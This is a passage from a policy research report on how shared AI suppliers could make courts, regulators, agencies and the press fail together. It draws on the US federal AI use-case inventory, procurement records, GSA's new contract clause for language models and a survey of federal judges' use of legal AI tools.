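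The set of test cases would have to be fairly large. If four systems each fail on 20% of 500 cases and their errors are independent, all four should fail together on an average of only 0.8 cases, so the test could detect only a large excess. Any two should fail together on an average of 20, so comparing pairs would be more reliable. The cases would also have to stay secret, since a vendor could otherwise train its product on them. Researchers would need to repeat the test whenever a supplier changed the model.

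## The case that shared suppliers are a small or acceptable risk

Mapping suppliers and running secret test cases in every court and newsroom would be expensive, and worth the money only if joint failure is a serious risk. There are four arguments for doubting that it is. Sharing an algorithm may do less harm than critics suppose, one good system may beat several poor ones, much shared use may never affect an institution's judgment, and measuring dependence could itself do damage.

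### From hiring to checks on power

Hedden and Raghavan weigh three objections to monoculture, where everyone who makes a certain kind of decision uses the same algorithm. They mostly consider an extreme case in which firms hire purely by one shared ranking, reasoning that if this is fairly harmless, milder forms probably are too.

Hedden and Raghavan are unconvinced by the objection that, when firms share a hiring algorithm, a person rejected by one will be rejected by all. They argue that the number of jobs is fixed. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people go without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm, and the runner-up at one firm can be the top choice at the next. They see no general reason to expect a shared algorithm to shut out a disadvantaged group more often than separate ones would. A shared algorithm may even make bias easier to find and remove, since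 the results come from a single ranking.

The agency objection to a single algorithm is that it might leave people too little control, because a rejected applicant can't try a different evaluator, or too much, because everyone can learn to game the same test. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that concerns about agency count both for and against a single algorithm. With separate algorithms, for example, sending more applications improves an applicant's chances of a good match, which favours people who can afford to apply widely.

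Hedden and Raghavan give more weight to the information objection. Several independent evaluators know more between them than one does, and they are less likely to give up on a good option after a few early disappointments. Hedden and Raghavan prove, in a simple model with two options, that over a long enough period people who pool everything they learn are more likely to miss the better option than people in separate groups. But a shared system could combine many algorithms into an ensemble. In their hiring simulations, a shared ensemble did slightly better than separate algorithms, and both beat a single ordinary algorithm. They therefore don't consider the objection decisive, though they concede that building such an ensemble may be impractical.

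The answer to the exclusion objection, like Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem, depends on competition for a limited number of jobs. It doesn't extend to accountability institutions, because nothing guarantees that they will catch a fixed number of errors. Hedden and Raghavan recognize a similar exception for film awards, where every jury can honour the same actor, so a shared ranking probably would exclude more people. They expect competition to soften the effect, since few people would watch a second ceremony that repeated the first. Newspapers face similar pressure to differ, but a judge gains nothing by disagreeing with a regulator. Hedden and Raghavan leave criminal justice, which is closer to this subject than hiring, to future work.

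Gaming a shared tool is also a bigger problem for oversight than for hiring. An applicant needs only one job, so gaming one firm's algorithm can pay off even if every firm uses a different one. An official hiding misconduct has to get past every check, so fooling one institution's tool achieves little unless all four institutions use the same tool, in which case it could be enough.

The theorem about exploration, by contrast, fits oversight better than hiring. It assumes that anyone can choose any option regardless of what others choose, which is roughly how committees, auditors and newspapers pick subjects to investigate. If they all asked the same model which agencies looked suspicious, they could all neglect the same one. Hedden and Raghavan accept that the theorem is a strong reason to use separate algorithms where its assumptions hold.

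Another argument is that market forces limit the damage, because a firm that can profit from independent information will go and get it. AI agents may not respond to such incentives as people do. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), which simulates a freight market, cites experiments by Ballestero and colleagues in which people diverged when the payoffs rewarded being different, but language models stayed as similar as before. In the simulated freight market, the AI agents agreed to an extreme degree on the first day, but how long this lasted depended on the market's institutions. Prices and capacity there responded to what the agents did, whereas courts have no price that rises when everyone reads a file the same way.

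Jain and colleagues reject the defence of monoculture on principle. They adopt Joseph Fishkin's theory of bottlenecks, under which a decision point that controls many people's opportunities is often objectionable even when its criteria are justified. They want several sources of authority. On this view, a single model that decided which complaints every watchdog read would be a problem even if it were accurate.

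A forced change of supplier could show whether the defence of shared suppliers holds outside hiring. If a ban made an agency stop using a model that its reviewing court still used, researchers could run the same planted errors through both institutions before and after the change and count how many got past both. If the number stayed the same after allowing for any difference in accuracy between the agency's old and new models, Hedden and Raghavan's optimism would hold beyond the cases their assumptions cover.

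### One good system or several weaker ones

Computer security experts have had a version of this argument about software monocultures. In 2003 Bruce Schneier co-wrote a paper warning that they were dangerous, Microsoft's above all. He qualified the warning in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier, 2010). Running two operating systems takes more money and expertise than running one, and he thinks a single system locked down by experts is far more secure than two configured by less skilled staff. He adds that having two suppliers is "little better than one", since the protection that diversity gives in nature comes from hundreds of varieties.

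*Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider 2008) reports on a workshop for the US Air Force that reached a more mixed conclusion. Using the same setup on every machine defends well against attacks that exploit configuration mistakes, because experts can check it once for everybody. It makes attacks on flaws in the software itself worse, because one flaw exposes every machine. The workshop advised the Air Force to go ahead with standard desktops and to add automatic variation, such as randomizing where each copy of a program stores its data in memory. The participants believed that configuration attacks were more common but had no data to confirm it.

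A shared AI system could have the same advantage. One expert team could set up document search and access rules for every court in a country, and test whether the tool reads annexes. A small court buying its own tool would probably do this worse, or not at all.

Splitting purchases also means more security reviews. *Cloud Security*, a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, gives cost estimates for FedRAMP, the programme that reviews cloud services for US agencies. Nearly all of the agencies' estimates for 2020 to 2022 were between $69,000 and $400,000 per service. Suppliers' estimates ranged from $300,000 to $3.7 million, though they didn't all include the same costs. Some services aren't reviewed at all. Nine agencies, including the Department of Health and Human Services, reported using unauthorized cloud services in the first quarter of fiscal year 2023.

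Customers seem to find a second supplier hard to justify. Less than 1% of UK cloud customers switch provider in a year, according to the Competition and Markets Authority's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025). Many think the drawbacks of using several clouds outweigh the benefits. They face fees for moving data out, incompatible interfaces, and staff skills that don't transfer between providers.

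Most of these costs, however, arise when one organization runs two systems. If a legislature and the courts each run one system, but from different suppliers, neither needs a second set of skills, although they lose the chance to share an expert team. Review costs needn't double either, because federal agencies can reuse one another's authorizations. In April 2023, 300 services had authorizations, which 24 agencies were using a total of 1,478 times. But this saving also gives agencies a reason to choose services that others already use.

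A 2023 breach shows how a shared supplier can expose both an overseer and the bodies it oversees. Schmitt and Wyden (2024), two US senators writing to the Pentagon, cite press reports that hackers associated with the Chinese government exploited weaknesses in email systems used by the State Department, the Commerce Department and the House of Representatives, and they blame Microsoft's security failures. They were objecting to a draft plan, described by Federal News Network, to require a full suite of Microsoft licences across the Pentagon's unclassified network. Axios' *Senators express "serious concern" with Pentagon's Microsoft plan* (2024) quotes their claim, which is advocacy and not a finding, that using several vendors would lower long-term costs and improve security.

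Engineers have tested a related question by having several teams write the same program. *N-version Design vs. One Good Version* (Hatton, 1997) concludes that several diverse versions working in parallel are more reliable than one excellent version, and cost-effective in the long run. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) checked this against two experiments. In the first, 27 versions each went through a million tests. A single version failed about 7 times in 10,000 on average. Three versions voting by majority failed 19 times less often, but still at least 25 times as often as they would have if the versions' errors had been independent.

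In the second experiment, voting cut failures by a factor of 2 to 64, depending on the conditions. The gain tended to shrink as the versions became more reliable, the opposite of the trend Hatton relied on. Popov and Strigini say in *Reliability of Diverse Systems* that people can't settle such disputes rationally until they agree on how to estimate the benefit of diversity in a given case.

For accountability institutions, the useful comparison is between two ways of spending the same budget. Suppose the best shared tool they could afford misses 5% of planted errors, while the two tools they would buy separately each miss 10%. If 6% of the errors get past both separate tools, the shared tool is better. If only 2% get past both, buying separately is better, even though each tool is worse.

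### Sharing a supplier without sharing judgment

A regulator might use Model X to review case files, a court to summarize evidence, a legislature to schedule meetings and a newspaper to check spelling. A count of users would show that all six pairs of institutions share a supplier, but only one pair, the regulator and the court, uses the model for work that shapes its judgments. The count would also give equal weight to a judge who opens a chatbot once a month and one who drafts with it every day.

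Even heavy use of one product needn't produce the same results everywhere. Schneier points out that the Storm worm infected only 1 to 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, partly because computers with the same operating system had different firewalls, updates and settings. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) reports that in Kaggle's data science contests, AI coding assistants appear to be standardizing how people write code, while people's approaches to the problems stay diverse. For example, more programmers now use the same arbitrary number, 42, to start a random process. If the same pattern held for courts and the press, rulings and newspaper articles could come to sound alike while judges and reporters still disagreed.

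It is hard to tell which uses are merely clerical. Spell-checking usually is, but search often isn't, because a tool that picks out 20 of the 400 documents in a file largely determines what the judge or reporter will read. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* warns that ideas can converge even when they look different on the surface, and that this is more likely when people also hand over the problem-solving strategy. A clerical tool can also cause trouble by failing, for example by leaving a court unable to schedule hearings.

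An institution could test its own search tool fairly cheaply by randomly assigning half of its cases to a second product for a month and comparing which documents staff cite in their final memos. If the citations hardly change, the shared supplier has little influence on the institution's judgment, and a user count overstates the institution's dependence. If they change a lot, search belongs in the register of critical uses. The test wouldn't show whether staff accept a model's errors once they have the right documents.

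### Publishing the map and setting a target

A published map of which institutions depend on which AI suppliers would show hackers where a single intrusion could do the most damage. It would be just as useful to a government that wanted to weaken oversight.

Attackers can often already guess much of what an index of suppliers would reveal, such as that many government offices use Microsoft. Freedom to Tinker (2004) describes a "monoculture penalty" on popular software, which attracts more attacks and spreads infections faster because the next machine probably runs the same program. An index would give attackers new and dangerous information if it showed which uses are critical and how long a replacement would take. Institutions could keep those details private and publish only supplier names, but then readers couldn't tell whether a newspaper uses a supplier to check spelling or to search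 leaked files.

Records of past attacks could show whether disclosing suppliers makes institutions more likely to be attacked. If institutions that publish detailed inventories suffered more attacks through the suppliers they list than similar institutions that publish nothing, secrecy would have a benefit. The comparison would have to account for size, because large agencies may both publish more and attract more attacks.

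Institutions could also game a numerical target for diversification. Hedden and Raghavan cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it, in discussing applicants who game a hiring test. A court that gives 5% of its AI spending to a second company doubles its number of suppliers, but its HHI falls only from 1 to 0.905. The CMA found a milder version of this pattern among large cloud customers, which often use several providers but spend most of their money with one. An institution could game the HHI too by splitting its budget equally between two products, which halves the index to 0.5 even if both run on the same base model.

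Token diversification can leave an institution worse off. Rich (2010) notes in *Thoughts on Diversity and False Diversity* that diversity lowers the risk of one catastrophic failure by adding more places to attack. A court that barely used its second supplier would have another company holding its confidential files, and probably nobody trained to move the work there in an emergency.

An outage drill would be harder to fake than a purchasing ratio. An outside auditor could cut off the main AI supplier without warning and count how many critical tasks staff finish on time. If institutions with lower concentration scores did no better in these drills, their scores would reflect only nominal purchases from other suppliers. A court with a single supplier, but with staff who could read the case files themselves, might do better than any of those institutions.

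## What procurement records and inventories show about agencies and regulators

An auditor who wants to cut off an agency's main AI supplier for a drill first has to find out which company it is. For US federal agencies, the obvious source is the AI use-case inventory, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) compiles each year from agencies' own reports. The 2025 edition has 3,611 entries. It is a fair guide to what agencies want AI for, but a poor one to whose models they depend on, because OMB doesn't ask for the base model and agencies often leave the supplier's name blank.

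### What agencies have to report

Congress wrote the inventory into law in the Advancing American AI Act of 2022, two years after an executive order first required it. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) gave agencies until 22 December 2025 to submit their entries and until 28 January 2026 to publish them. Agencies had to include planned purchases, pilots, tools in use and recently retired tools, whether the AI was a separate product or a feature of other software.

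The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't have to take part in the federal inventory of AI uses. Other agencies leave out AI used in national security systems and in most basic and applied research. They may also keep an entry out of the public version where the law allows, but not to hide inefficiency or lawbreaking or to avoid embarrassment. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, AI Analytics' online rebuild of OMB's data file, shows 24 entries whose details the agency withheld. Agencies can also remove entries, so the true number withheld may be higher.

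OMB's form has more than twenty possible fields, covering the problem the AI is meant to solve, what it produces, whether the agency bought or built it, and the vendor's name, but none is for the base model or the cloud host. An agency might mention the model when it describes the training data, and an analyst might be able to guess the host from the name of the system that passed security review, but neither is reliable.

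OMB also lets agencies report twenty common uses collectively, because it considers it impractical to list everyday commercial software individually. These uses include writing first drafts, summarizing long reports, searching agency information and generating code. A department where 30,000 people summarize documents with a chatbot can report that use once. The mistake in the benefits case from the start of this report began with this kind of use. Agencies must still report a common use individually if they class it as high-impact, but few summaries are likely to qualify.

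### What 3,611 entries add up to

According to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*, 56 agencies reported use cases. A version of Microsoft's Copilot appears in 102 of the reported use cases (less than 3%), and Anthropic's Claude appears in 25 (less than 1%).

These percentages are a poor guide to how many people use either product, because a chatbot deployed to 10,000 employees can be one line in a collective list, while a pilot with a dozen users gets its own entry. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* quotes Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, as saying that more than three quarters of the large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act reported deploying at least one major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees in 2025.

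The separate lists of common uses may be a better source for this purpose. The Department of Energy (DOE) publishes such a list, with estimated licence counts for each category of use. Licence counts overstate dependence, as the half-used Copilot licences in the House showed, but they at least distinguish a dozen users from 10,000.

Estimates of the inventory's growth since 2024 also differ, because they start from different 2024 totals. Government Executive reports 105%, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports 69%. *AI in Action*, by the federal chief information officer, Martorana (2025), reported more than 1,700 uses from 37 agencies in January 2025, and Government Executive's starting figure of 1,757 is consistent with that early count. The final total was 2,133 across 41 agencies, according to FedScoop's *The US government’s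 annual tally of AI uses is on its way*. The 2025 figure is 2.06 times the early total and 1.69 times the final one. The 69% estimate is the fairer comparison because it uses the final 2024 count.

Even the 69% rise overstates how much agencies' use of AI grew. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, and a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had begun reporting research uses it previously left out, with no major change in use. Without NASA, the total rose from 2,115 to 3,186, or 51%. Brookings points out that some of that rise may also reflect clearer instructions. An index based on the number of entries would have shown a sharp rise in NASA's dependence on AI in a year when, by NASA's account, little had changed.

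About half of the entries can't create dependence now. AI Analytics counts 1,479 uses that agencies had not yet deployed and 314 that they had retired, compared with 1,040 in regular operation and 440 pilots. The remaining entries don't list a stage. A measure of dependence should start with the 1,040 uses in regular operation and treat the planned uses as a separate forecast.

Some agencies' AI inventories are missing or late. The Small Business Administration published its first in March 2026, although it had used a machine-learning tool against loan fraud since at least 2021, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*. The GAO, Congress's audit agency, had earlier recommended that fifteen agencies correct or complete their inventories. Entries also change after publication. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all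 were ready* reported that the Department of Veterans Affairs moved four high-impact uses from "deployed" to an earlier stage or to "retired" around an April 2026 deadline for safety checks. Researchers who downloaded the file in March could therefore get different totals from those who downloaded it in May.

### How often agencies name a supplier

The 445 high-impact entries are the best test of the supplier field, because failures in these uses could do the most harm to the public. AI Analytics' *The vendor field, exactly as agencies reported it* finds that agencies filled in the field for 115 of them, or 26%. Eleven of those contain only a placeholder, such as "Not available", "Law Enforcement Sensitive (LES)" or "AI Service Provider", which the FBI entered for three of its licence plate readers. At most 104 entries, or 23%, therefore name a supplier.

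The blanks are concentrated in one department. These are the agencies with the most high-impact entries, and the number with anything in the supplier field, from the two AI Analytics lists:

| Agency | High-impact entries | Supplier field filled in |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 215 | 2 at most |
| Justice | 114 | 57 |
| Homeland Security | 55 | 34 |
| Energy | 29 | 9 |
| Social Security | 9 | 4 |
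| National Credit Union Administration | 5 | 3 |

Outside Veterans Affairs, agencies filled in the field about half the time. Every figure here comes from a secondary site's rebuild of OMB's file, so any error in the rebuild would affect them all. The rebuild's totals of 3,611 and 445 match those that Brookings and the trade press report.

So many entries don't identify the supplier that nobody can calculate a useful concentration index. Agencies name OpenAI in at least four high-impact entries, two of them jointly with Microsoft. OpenAI's share could range from about 1%, if it is none of the unidentified suppliers, to more than three quarters, if it is all of them. The true share is surely nearer the lower figure, since many of these tools recognize faces or read medical scans, but the inventory doesn't contain enough information to narrow the range.

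The "high-impact" label is also a poor measure of how critical an AI use is. It applies when AI output is the principal basis for a decision that affects people's rights or safety. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that this test is "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, said it can be very hard to tell whether AI is the principal basis for a decision, and much easier to tell whether it is part of the process at all.

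Under this rule, an official who reads an AI summary before deciding can say that the decision rests on human judgment. Agencies reported 110 uses that they had presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not. Brookings also found 32 uses that agencies had flagged as affecting rights or safety in 2024 and downgraded in 2025, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. In more than half of these cases, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. A measure of criticality would instead have to identify what work would stop or get worse without the tool.

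The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard has fields for the supplier and for the model's name and version. However, it covers only tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly, so it may not cover a chatbot that officials use to summarize files. The Dutch government's Algorithm Register has fields for the supplier and for a free-text description of how the algorithm works, so readers learn the base model only if the public body chooses to mention it.

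Adding the UK's model fields to the US form would be a small change, and it would let an analyst see, for example, whether Copilot at one agency and a custom tool at another both run on an OpenAI model. But it would help only if the US kept its broader scope and extended the fields to the collective lists. Otherwise, the government would publish the exact model behind a specialist tool with twenty users but nothing about the chatbot that all staff use.

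### Regulators and watchdogs in the records

Reporters have followed the FDA's Elsa more closely than other regulators' tools, which appear in the high-impact list with little more than a name. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration uses an Amazon tool to remove personal information. The Environmental Protection Agency's enforcement office has a tool from a University of Chicago lab for enforcing the hazardous waste law. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a bank regulator, uses a consultancy's software to score writing tests and lists it under human resources. The Justice Department's Antitrust Division uses a product from Veritone, whose software several other parts of the department also use.

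The National Credit Union Administration supervises credit unions, which are member-owned lenders. Five of its six inventory entries are high-impact, and three of those name a supplier: Moody's for stress tests, Andrew Davidson & Co. for mortgage securities and CoStar for commercial property. If a credit union bought the same Moody's model to check its own resilience, both the credit union and its supervisor could miss an error in the model. A register limited to chatbots would not capture this kind of joint failure.

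Apart from Amazon, these suppliers aren't the companies behind the best-known chatbots, most likely because the two kinds of record cover different work. Regulators buy specialist tools from specialist companies and list them individually, while uses such as drafting, searching and summarizing go into consolidated lists. The Federal Reserve, a central bank that also supervises banks, publishes both kinds of list in its *AI Use Case Inventory* (2026). Two regulators could have completely different individual lists even if all their staff used the same chatbot.

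A count of shared suppliers can also overstate how far agencies depend on the same AI. The Justice Department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, reports a licence plate index from Thomson Reuters, and the office that supports federal prosecutors is piloting CoCounsel, the same company's legal research assistant. The count would record an overlap between the watchdog and the prosecutors it may investigate, but the two products probably have little in common beyond the vendor. The overlap would matter much more if the inspector general also adopted CoCounsel to review case files, but the count would stay the same.

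### Why one vendor can lead without anyone choosing it

Brock Webb estimated concentration more directly for the main federal statistical agencies, which produce official figures such as the census. Using their 2024 and 2025 inventories, he found that a single vendor's products made up 46% of the AI these agencies bought. He attributes this to the timing of security authorizations under FedRAMP, the cloud review programme, rather than to a deliberate choice.

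If agencies can buy only what has passed the review, the first big supplier to pass will receive most of the early orders. Agencies that never consulted one another will end up with the same product because they all chose from the same short list. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) tells agencies to pay attention to vendor sourcing, data portability and interoperability to avoid "significant and costly dependencies on a single vendor", but an agency can follow that advice and still have only one authorized product to choose from.

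If Webb's explanation is right, the leading vendor's share of new purchases should fall as rival products gain authorization, which later inventories can test. If the share stays near 46%, something else is keeping agencies with that vendor, such as staff training or the cost of moving data, and more authorizations won't change that.

His other main finding suggests that the dependence is still fairly shallow. The growth these agencies reported came mostly from coding tools and office assistants, and much less from the systems that produce official statistics. Losing the vendor would slow programmers and office staff, but on this evidence it would not by itself stop the agencies from producing census figures.

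### Why spending shares say little

Contract records seem to offer harder evidence than self-reported inventories because they document spending. For *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) searched federal contracts for descriptions that mention "AI" or "artificial intelligence". Their latest batch, which is labeled "2026" but covers September 2023 to March 2026, contains 1,743 such contracts with a total potential value of $91.8 billion. The Defense Department accounts for $90.7 billion of that, or 98.9% by their calculation.

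Potential value is the most that the contracts could be worth. By March 2026 the government had committed only $7.2 billion. The Defense Department accounts for 76% of the contracts by number, compared with 98.9% by potential value.

The spending data and the inventory cover mostly different parts of the government. Nearly all the potential spending is at the Department of Defense, which is exempt from the inventory. The Department of Health and Human Services, which reports more AI uses than any other agency, accounts for $138 million of the potential spending, or 0.15%. NASA, second in the inventory, accounts for 0.05%. An index weighted by potential spending would therefore almost entirely reflect the military's suppliers.

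Prices also make spending a less reliable measure of dependence. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole government, has made agreements under the OneGov programme that price AI access at $1 or less per agency. Suppose a regulator gives 50,000 employees a chatbot for $1 and pays $2 million for a fraud detection model that twenty analysts use. The chatbot accounts for 0.00005% of its AI spending. If the price later rose to $200 per employee, that share would jump to 83%, even if nobody changed how they worked. Before the increase, the regulator could have become heavily dependent on the chatbot without the spending data showing it.

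Contracts can also obscure which company supplies the model. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered their models through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds while waiting for their own FedRAMP approval, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*. A payment to Amazon might therefore be for Claude or for storage. The Defense Department used Claude through a contract with the data company Palantir, according to Wall Street Journal reports that Brookings cites, so a search for contracts with Anthropic would have missed it.

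Bundled licences cause a similar problem. If an agency gets Copilot as part of a larger Microsoft agreement, the contract description may not mention AI, and a search like the one Denford and his colleagues ran would miss it. GSA's own chatbot, GSAi, is even harder to classify because users can choose between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Finding out which of the three staff rely on would require usage logs.

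An agency can depend on another agency's supplier. NEC, a Japanese electronics company, appears in nine high-impact entries from four parts of the Department of Homeland Security, more than any other company that agencies name. In one of these entries, Immigration and Customs Enforcement states that it accesses NEC's technology through Customs and Border Protection and "does not contract directly with NEC". The AI Analytics list therefore shows a link that the agency's own contracts would not.

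Purchase records are still useful for finding products that an agency forgot to report and for showing when it switched suppliers. But to learn whether a civilian regulator could work without a supplier, a researcher would do better with data that the agency's technology office probably already has: how many people used each product last month, how many requests they sent, and which model processed them.

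### What contractors must now disclose

GSA came close to requiring something like a supplier register. In March 2026 it proposed a contract clause that would have required vendors on its main purchasing schedule to disclose every AI system they used to carry out an order, according to Mondaq's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause For Schedule Contracts* (2026). The draft also made vendors responsible for companies that supplied AI to them indirectly, which could have revealed the base models behind many products.

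After heavy criticism from industry and a second draft in June, GSA issued a narrower clause on 28 September. It took effect on 19 October, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. GSA adopted it as a "class deviation", a policy change it can apply at once, and formal rulemaking with public comment is due to follow.

The clause applies when GSA buys a product in which a language model is a material feature and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. It does not apply if the model is incidental to the product or if the contractor uses the model only for internal work, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). The clause expressly covers office software with AI features, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, so a bundled assistant may well be covered.

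Among other things, contractors must:

- report within seven days any material change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes answers less accurate;
- disclose whether anyone modified or configured the model to satisfy a foreign government;
- report security incidents that may affect government data within 72 hours;
- make available a summary of the steps the system recorded on the way to an answer, including any documents it looked up.

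Agencies' logs could help them detect shared steering by showing whether two agencies' tools kept retrieving the same few sources on a disputed subject.

The duty to report changes might not require a contractor to disclose that it had replaced Claude with Gemini if it judged the new model just as accurate and safe, even though the switch could leave a regulator and a court using the same base model. A contractor may also not know about a change. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) points out that a company building on someone else's model may depend on the developer for this information. The notices go to the government's contracting staff, so outside researchers would see them only if agencies published them.

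The clause could also make different suppliers' models more alike. Earlier drafts would have required vendors to follow "unbiased AI principles" that barred partisan or ideological judgments. The final version calls only for reasonable efforts to make the model accurate and objective. But the government can still test models automatically for bias, truthfulness, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factors it chooses, and can suspend a model at any time.

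If the government tested every supplier with the same questions, each company would have a reason to train its model to pass, and the models could start refusing the same requests and omitting the same criticisms. The preference for American systems free of foreign control also encourages uniformity by narrowing the choice of suppliers. According to FedScoop, the final clause exempts fully open models, but not those whose developers publish only the weights, from the foreign-control requirements that contractors must pass on to their subcontractors.

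The effect may be small. "Reasonable efforts" is a loose standard, and developers say they already want much of what GSA wants, such as acknowledging uncertainty. Companies could also build separate versions for the government, which would make agencies' tools more alike without affecting a newspaper's. Researchers could check for the effect by running the monthly test for steering on both the government and commercial versions of several companies' models. If the government versions became more alike while the commercial ones did not, researchers would first suspect the contract terms.

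## What surveys and approved-tool lists show about courts and legislatures

The agency inventory leaves out Congress and the federal courts. Outsiders know about AI use there mainly from one random-sample survey of judges, partial records of House spending, and officials and staff who talk to reporters. This evidence is fairly good for identifying which products people use, but poor for identifying which company's model produces the answers.

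### What federal judges report using

Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, compiled a list of 1,738 active federal judges and divided it into bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges. In December 2025 they emailed a short survey to a stratified random sample of 502 judges, about 29% of each group, and received 112 responses.

Of those 112 judges, 61.6% had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their judicial work, and 22.4% used one weekly or daily. These are the seven most used tools:

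| Tool | Owner | Any use | Weekly or daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI-Assisted or Deep Research | Thomson Reuters | 38.4% | 13.4% |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | 28.6% | 4.5% |
| CoCounsel | Thomson Reuters | 20.6% | 8.1% |
| Copilot | Microsoft | 15.2% | 2.7% |
| Gemini | Google | 15.2% | 2.7% |
| Protégé or Lexis+ AI | LexisNexis | 8.1% | 1.8% |
| Grok | xAI | 4.5% | 0.9% |

With a random sample, one can estimate how far these figures might be off by chance. For a share p among n respondents from a population of N, the 95% margin of error is about

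1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) × √((N − n)/(N − 1))

For the 61.6% figure, this comes to 8.7 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be from 53% to 70%. For weekly or daily use, the range is about 15% to 30%. The formula doesn't work for very small counts, such as the single judge who reported using Claude. For that count, an exact calculation gives an upper limit of about 5% of federal judges, or some 85 people.

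The margin of error covers chance variation in sampling but not non-response bias, which arises when the people who answer differ from those who don't. Judges who like AI may have been more willing to reply, or judges who use it may have preferred not to admit it, and Jaitley and colleagues can't tell which. If 40% of the 390 judges who didn't answer use AI, the share in the whole sample would be 45%, and if 80% of them do, it would be 76%. Uneven response rates between types of judge matter much less. Among appeals judges, 11.8% replied, compared with 33.7% of bankruptcy judges, but weighting each type by its true numbers raises the estimated share who use AI only from 61.6% to 63%.

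The wording of a question can also change the result. When Jaitley and colleagues asked what judges used AI for, 51% chose "I don't use AI in my work". Fifteen of those judges had already reported using one of the listed tools, three of them weekly. A survey that asked only whether judges use AI would have missed these fifteen, who may think of Westlaw's AI search as just Westlaw.

The most common use was legal research, which 30% of judges reported. Only 1.8% used AI to draft orders, opinions or other documents filed in cases, and 4.5% used it to inform decisions. Research is close to a court's core duty, because a judge can't apply a precedent that the search didn't find. Judges also reported that in 39.8% of chambers, other people, such as law clerks, used AI for research. This figure could be too low, since several judges didn't know what their clerks did. One judge who uses no AI tools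 gets research findings from a spouse who uses them.

Judges' precautions about AI may lead their chambers to use the same suppliers. According to LawSites, a legal technology blog, one judge allows AI only within Westlaw or Lexis research tools, and another formally prohibits AI but makes an exception for research in Westlaw. These rules are a sensible way to avoid invented cases, because the tools can look up real ones. But if many judges adopted them, the courts would depend on two publishers for their AI research.

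### Why the percentages are not market shares

The figures for all twelve tools add up to about 135%, because a judge could name several. The 69 judges who use AI named 151 tools, or just over two each. The figures count a judge who rarely opens a tool the same as one who opens it every day. Dividing them all by 1.35 to make them add up to 100% would give Westlaw's AI a "share" of 28%, but would not correct for how often judges use each tool. ChatGPT has three quarters as many users as Westlaw's AI, but only a third as many weekly or daily users.

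Adding up the figures for products with the same owner is also wrong, because a judge may use more than one of them. Thomson Reuters owns both Westlaw and CoCounsel, so its AI products would reach between 38% of respondents (if every CoCounsel user also used Westlaw's AI) and 59% (if no judge used both).

The range is much narrower for regular users. Fifteen judges used Westlaw's AI weekly or daily, and nine used CoCounsel that often. LawSites reports that 17 judges (15.2% of respondents) used any legal AI tool weekly or daily, so at least seven used both. Between 15 and 17 of the 25 judges who regularly used AI of any kind therefore regularly used a Thomson Reuters tool. That is at least 60%, a high share of a very small group. Jaitley and colleagues could replace these bounds with an exact figure by publishing how many judges use each combination of tools.

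### The models inside legal research tools

Only one judge reported using Claude, but many more may be using it through Thomson Reuters's CoCounsel Legal. In March 2026, Thomson Reuters (2026) announced that it had rebuilt the product with Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building AI agents. The company told Artificial Lawyer, in *Thomson Reuters, Anthropic + A Surprise Video* (2026), that Claude was "part of the architecture" of the new version. TechIntelPro's *Thomson Reuters CoCounsel Reaches 1 Million Users Globally* also lists OpenAI's and Google's models in CoCounsel, so the product may use Claude for only some tasks.

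LexisNexis, the main rival, uses some of the same suppliers. Its Protégé assistant has a legal mode and a general mode. LexisNexis listed Claude, GPT and Mistral models behind the legal mode, and LawSites' *LexisNexis Launches Protégé General AI* (2025) gave the same list that August. The general mode offers models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, according to LexisNexis' *General AI in Lexis+® with Protégé*. A judge who uses Protégé and one who uses CoCounsel may therefore get answers from the same model, although they buy from competing publishers.

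Neither judge would necessarily know, because the default setting in Protégé's general mode is "Best Fit", which LexisNexis says can choose a model for each task automatically. The lists also go out of date quickly. The legal mode's 2025 list included models that now have newer versions.

Going by product names alone, a withdrawal of Anthropic's models would affect one of the 112 judges in the survey. Given these disclosures, it could affect between 23 and 32 of them (21% to 29%), counting everyone who used CoCounsel or Protégé. This range is an upper estimate, because the survey took place before Thomson Reuters released the new CoCounsel, some judges may not have moved to it, and both publishers could probably switch to another model for at least some tasks. It is also unclear which model Westlaw's own AI search, the most popular tool in the survey, uses.

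Westlaw and CoCounsel also share source material. Thomson Reuters (2025) launched CoCounsel Legal with a research function that draws on Westlaw's content, so if Westlaw failed to flag a case as overruled, both products could repeat the mistake. But judges already relied on Westlaw's database long before it had AI, so a supplier index that counted all of that reliance as AI risk would exaggerate how much has changed.

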